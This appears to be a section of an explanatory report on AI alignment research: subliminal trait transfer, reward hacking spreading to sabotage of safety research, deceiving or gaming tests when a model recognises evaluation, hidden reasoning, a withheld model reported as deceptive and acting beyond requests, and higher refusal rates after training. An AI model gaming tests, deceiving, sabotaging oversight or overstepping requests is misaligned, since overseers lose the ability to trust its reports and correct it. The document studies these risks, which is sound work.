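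The guarantee does not hold for a student with different starting weights, because its J is different and its outputs differ from the teacher's for reasons unrelated to the trait. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) also stresses that the proof covers a first step close to the shared starting weights, while real training takes many steps.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens over many training steps. They used two networks, a teacher and a student, that started from the same weights. Each had ten outputs for recognising digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It then classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

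The student's gradient was almost at right angles to the gradient for recognising digits, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but the overlap was positive on 78% of steps. When the researchers removed this overlap at each step, digit accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. Removing the overlap could work well as a safeguard, but only if a developer knows the unwanted trait in advance and has data that measures it.

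### How fragile is the effect in language models?

In language models, the effect depends heavily on the fine-tuning method. Most experiments on open models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. The addition's rank is the number of independent directions it can use. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

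The system prompt also affected the result. With the best rank and the same system prompt in training and testing, a student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals, up from 8.9% before training. Without the system prompt, the figure was 12.9%.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains much of this. Telling the teacher to love an animal acts like adding a vector to the teacher's activations, and the student learns a similar vector from the numbers. For some animals, adding such a vector did not change the original model's preferences, and students did not learn to prefer those animals either. Different models represent the same animal by different directions, so the numbers usually affect only copies of the teacher's own model.

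Nief and colleagues are right that the effect transmits preferences unreliably. However, the digit experiment trained all of a network's weights, so the effect in general does not depend on LoRA. Companies often train new models on the outputs of related older ones, and reading those outputs may not reveal everything the new models learn from them.

### What learning to cheat does elsewhere

Emergent misalignment usually comes from deliberately bad data. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a more natural cause, reward hacking. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning in environments where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety research (recounted by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues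 at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, 2026).

Inoculation prompting reduced this spread. This fits the persona explanation, since cheating with permission says less about a model's character than cheating against instructions.

Learning to cheat on some tasks does not always make a model misbehave widely on others. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but it showed 0% misalignment on their main test. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that exploits learned in four artificial environments transferred to others in "structured but limited ways". Scores for ordinary performance sometimes stayed the same or improved, and a developer who watched only those scores would then have missed the cheating.

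### Training good behaviour

Good behaviour can spread as well. Jagadeesh and colleagues wrote a dataset of difficult conversations that called for traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. They replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with these conversations and rewarded the model for showing the traits. They trained another model on only the standard data, with the same amount of computing.

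The first model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the model did significantly worse on three. In a stricter test, where the 5% consisted only of conversations about health, the model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

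The improvement came from the reward, because training on the same conversations with a reward for general helpfulness produced no significant improvement. The model did refuse more requests, including 2.7% of everyday ones compared with 1.5%, but it also did better on questions that both models answered.

The gain averaged a smaller 3.6 points on the 16 evaluations that used real conversations with users, so part of the larger figure may reflect artificial test questions. Many of the evaluations also measure something close to honesty, which the training rewarded directly, so the behaviour may have spread less far than the number of evaluations suggests. Still, this is good evidence that developers can improve a model's behaviour in areas they did not train, without knowing which weights are responsible.

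The training may also make later damage less severe. The model's score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08 after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that any long run of reinforcement learning might have given similar protection.

### Steering and editing as controls

Changing activations directly can be fast and precise when researchers know what to change. When Vetter and colleagues steered single features in four open models, up to 62% of an aligned model's answers became misaligned, and misaligned models returned close to their original rates of misalignment. But Wang and colleagues had to limit the strength of their steering to keep incoherent answers to 10% or less.

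Nadaf tried to prevent misalignment by removing the persona directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. However, the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data, which was giving bad advice. The method would likewise stop a model from learning a useful skill that depended on the same directions.

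Repairing the weights after training was less successful. Nadaf tried three kinds of edit, and none removed the tendency. After the most precise one, other weights re-created about 97% of the pattern in the activations. Anyone who relies on an edit therefore has to check what the network does afterwards, not just whether the edit removed its target.

### "We cannot understand it, so we cannot control it"

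This common argument needs several premises:

- Nobody understands a large network well enough to predict what it will do in situations that nobody has tested.
- Controlling a system means ensuring that it behaves acceptably in every situation that matters.
- Some of those situations will be ones that nobody has tested.
- Only an understanding of the network could tell us what it will do in them.

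The first premise is true of today's language models. So is the third, because there are far too many possible prompts. The second sets a very high standard for control. If control means only making good behaviour more likely, OpenAI's experiment achieved control without any explanation of the network.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful, because people predict untested cases from tested ones all the time. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. Regulators approve medicines mainly on the results of trials, and engineers used many materials long before physicists could explain their strength. On this view, good testing of a language model matters more than a theory of how it works.

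Testing covers only some of the situations in which a model will be used. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Over a billion requests, a rate just under that limit would produce about 300,000 failures. The limit holds only if the tests are a random sample of real use, and new uses or deliberate attacks can make real use very different from the tests. Drug trials can miss rare side effects for a similar reason, but human bodies vary much less than the tasks people give to a language model.

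Unlike a medicine in a clinical trial, a model may recognise that it is being tested. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI researchers examined a reinforcement learning run for o3 that included no safety training. The share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, and earlier work had shown that this awareness affected its behaviour. A model that behaves well because it thinks it is being tested may therefore behave badly in other situations.

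Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of cases, but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten. It will misbehave in only 0.5% of tests, and running more tests of the same kind would not reveal the 5% rate.

Further training can make this harder to detect. In a test where the model could falsify records, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% late in that run to 0.7% in the released o3. Written reasoning about graders or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had become more honest or had stopped writing such reasoning down.

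The argument therefore fails to show that control is impossible, but it makes a much stronger case that we cannot be sure control has worked. Partial understanding of a model's internals can help reduce that uncertainty. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into good ones, the toxic persona latent became more active with only 5% bad data, but their tests detected no misalignment until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

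### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them. The company had expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, and such faults could do the most harm in that kind of work.

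Testing worked in this case, because it found serious faults before the public could use the model. But the faults remained after training at one of the best-resourced laboratories, and finding them did not show which examples or rewards had caused them. Withholding a release protects only the public, since the model can still do damage inside the company. Jain said OpenAI wants its development to be safe there too.

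Developers who find a fault this way usually change the training and test again, which can make the test less reliable. Suppose the fault is deception and they try 100 changes. Twenty remove the deception, 10 teach the model to hide it from the test, and 70 do neither. Thirty versions then pass, and a third of those are still deceptive. Developers can reduce this risk by holding back some tests until the end and never using them to choose between versions, though a model that can tell when it is being tested could pass those too.
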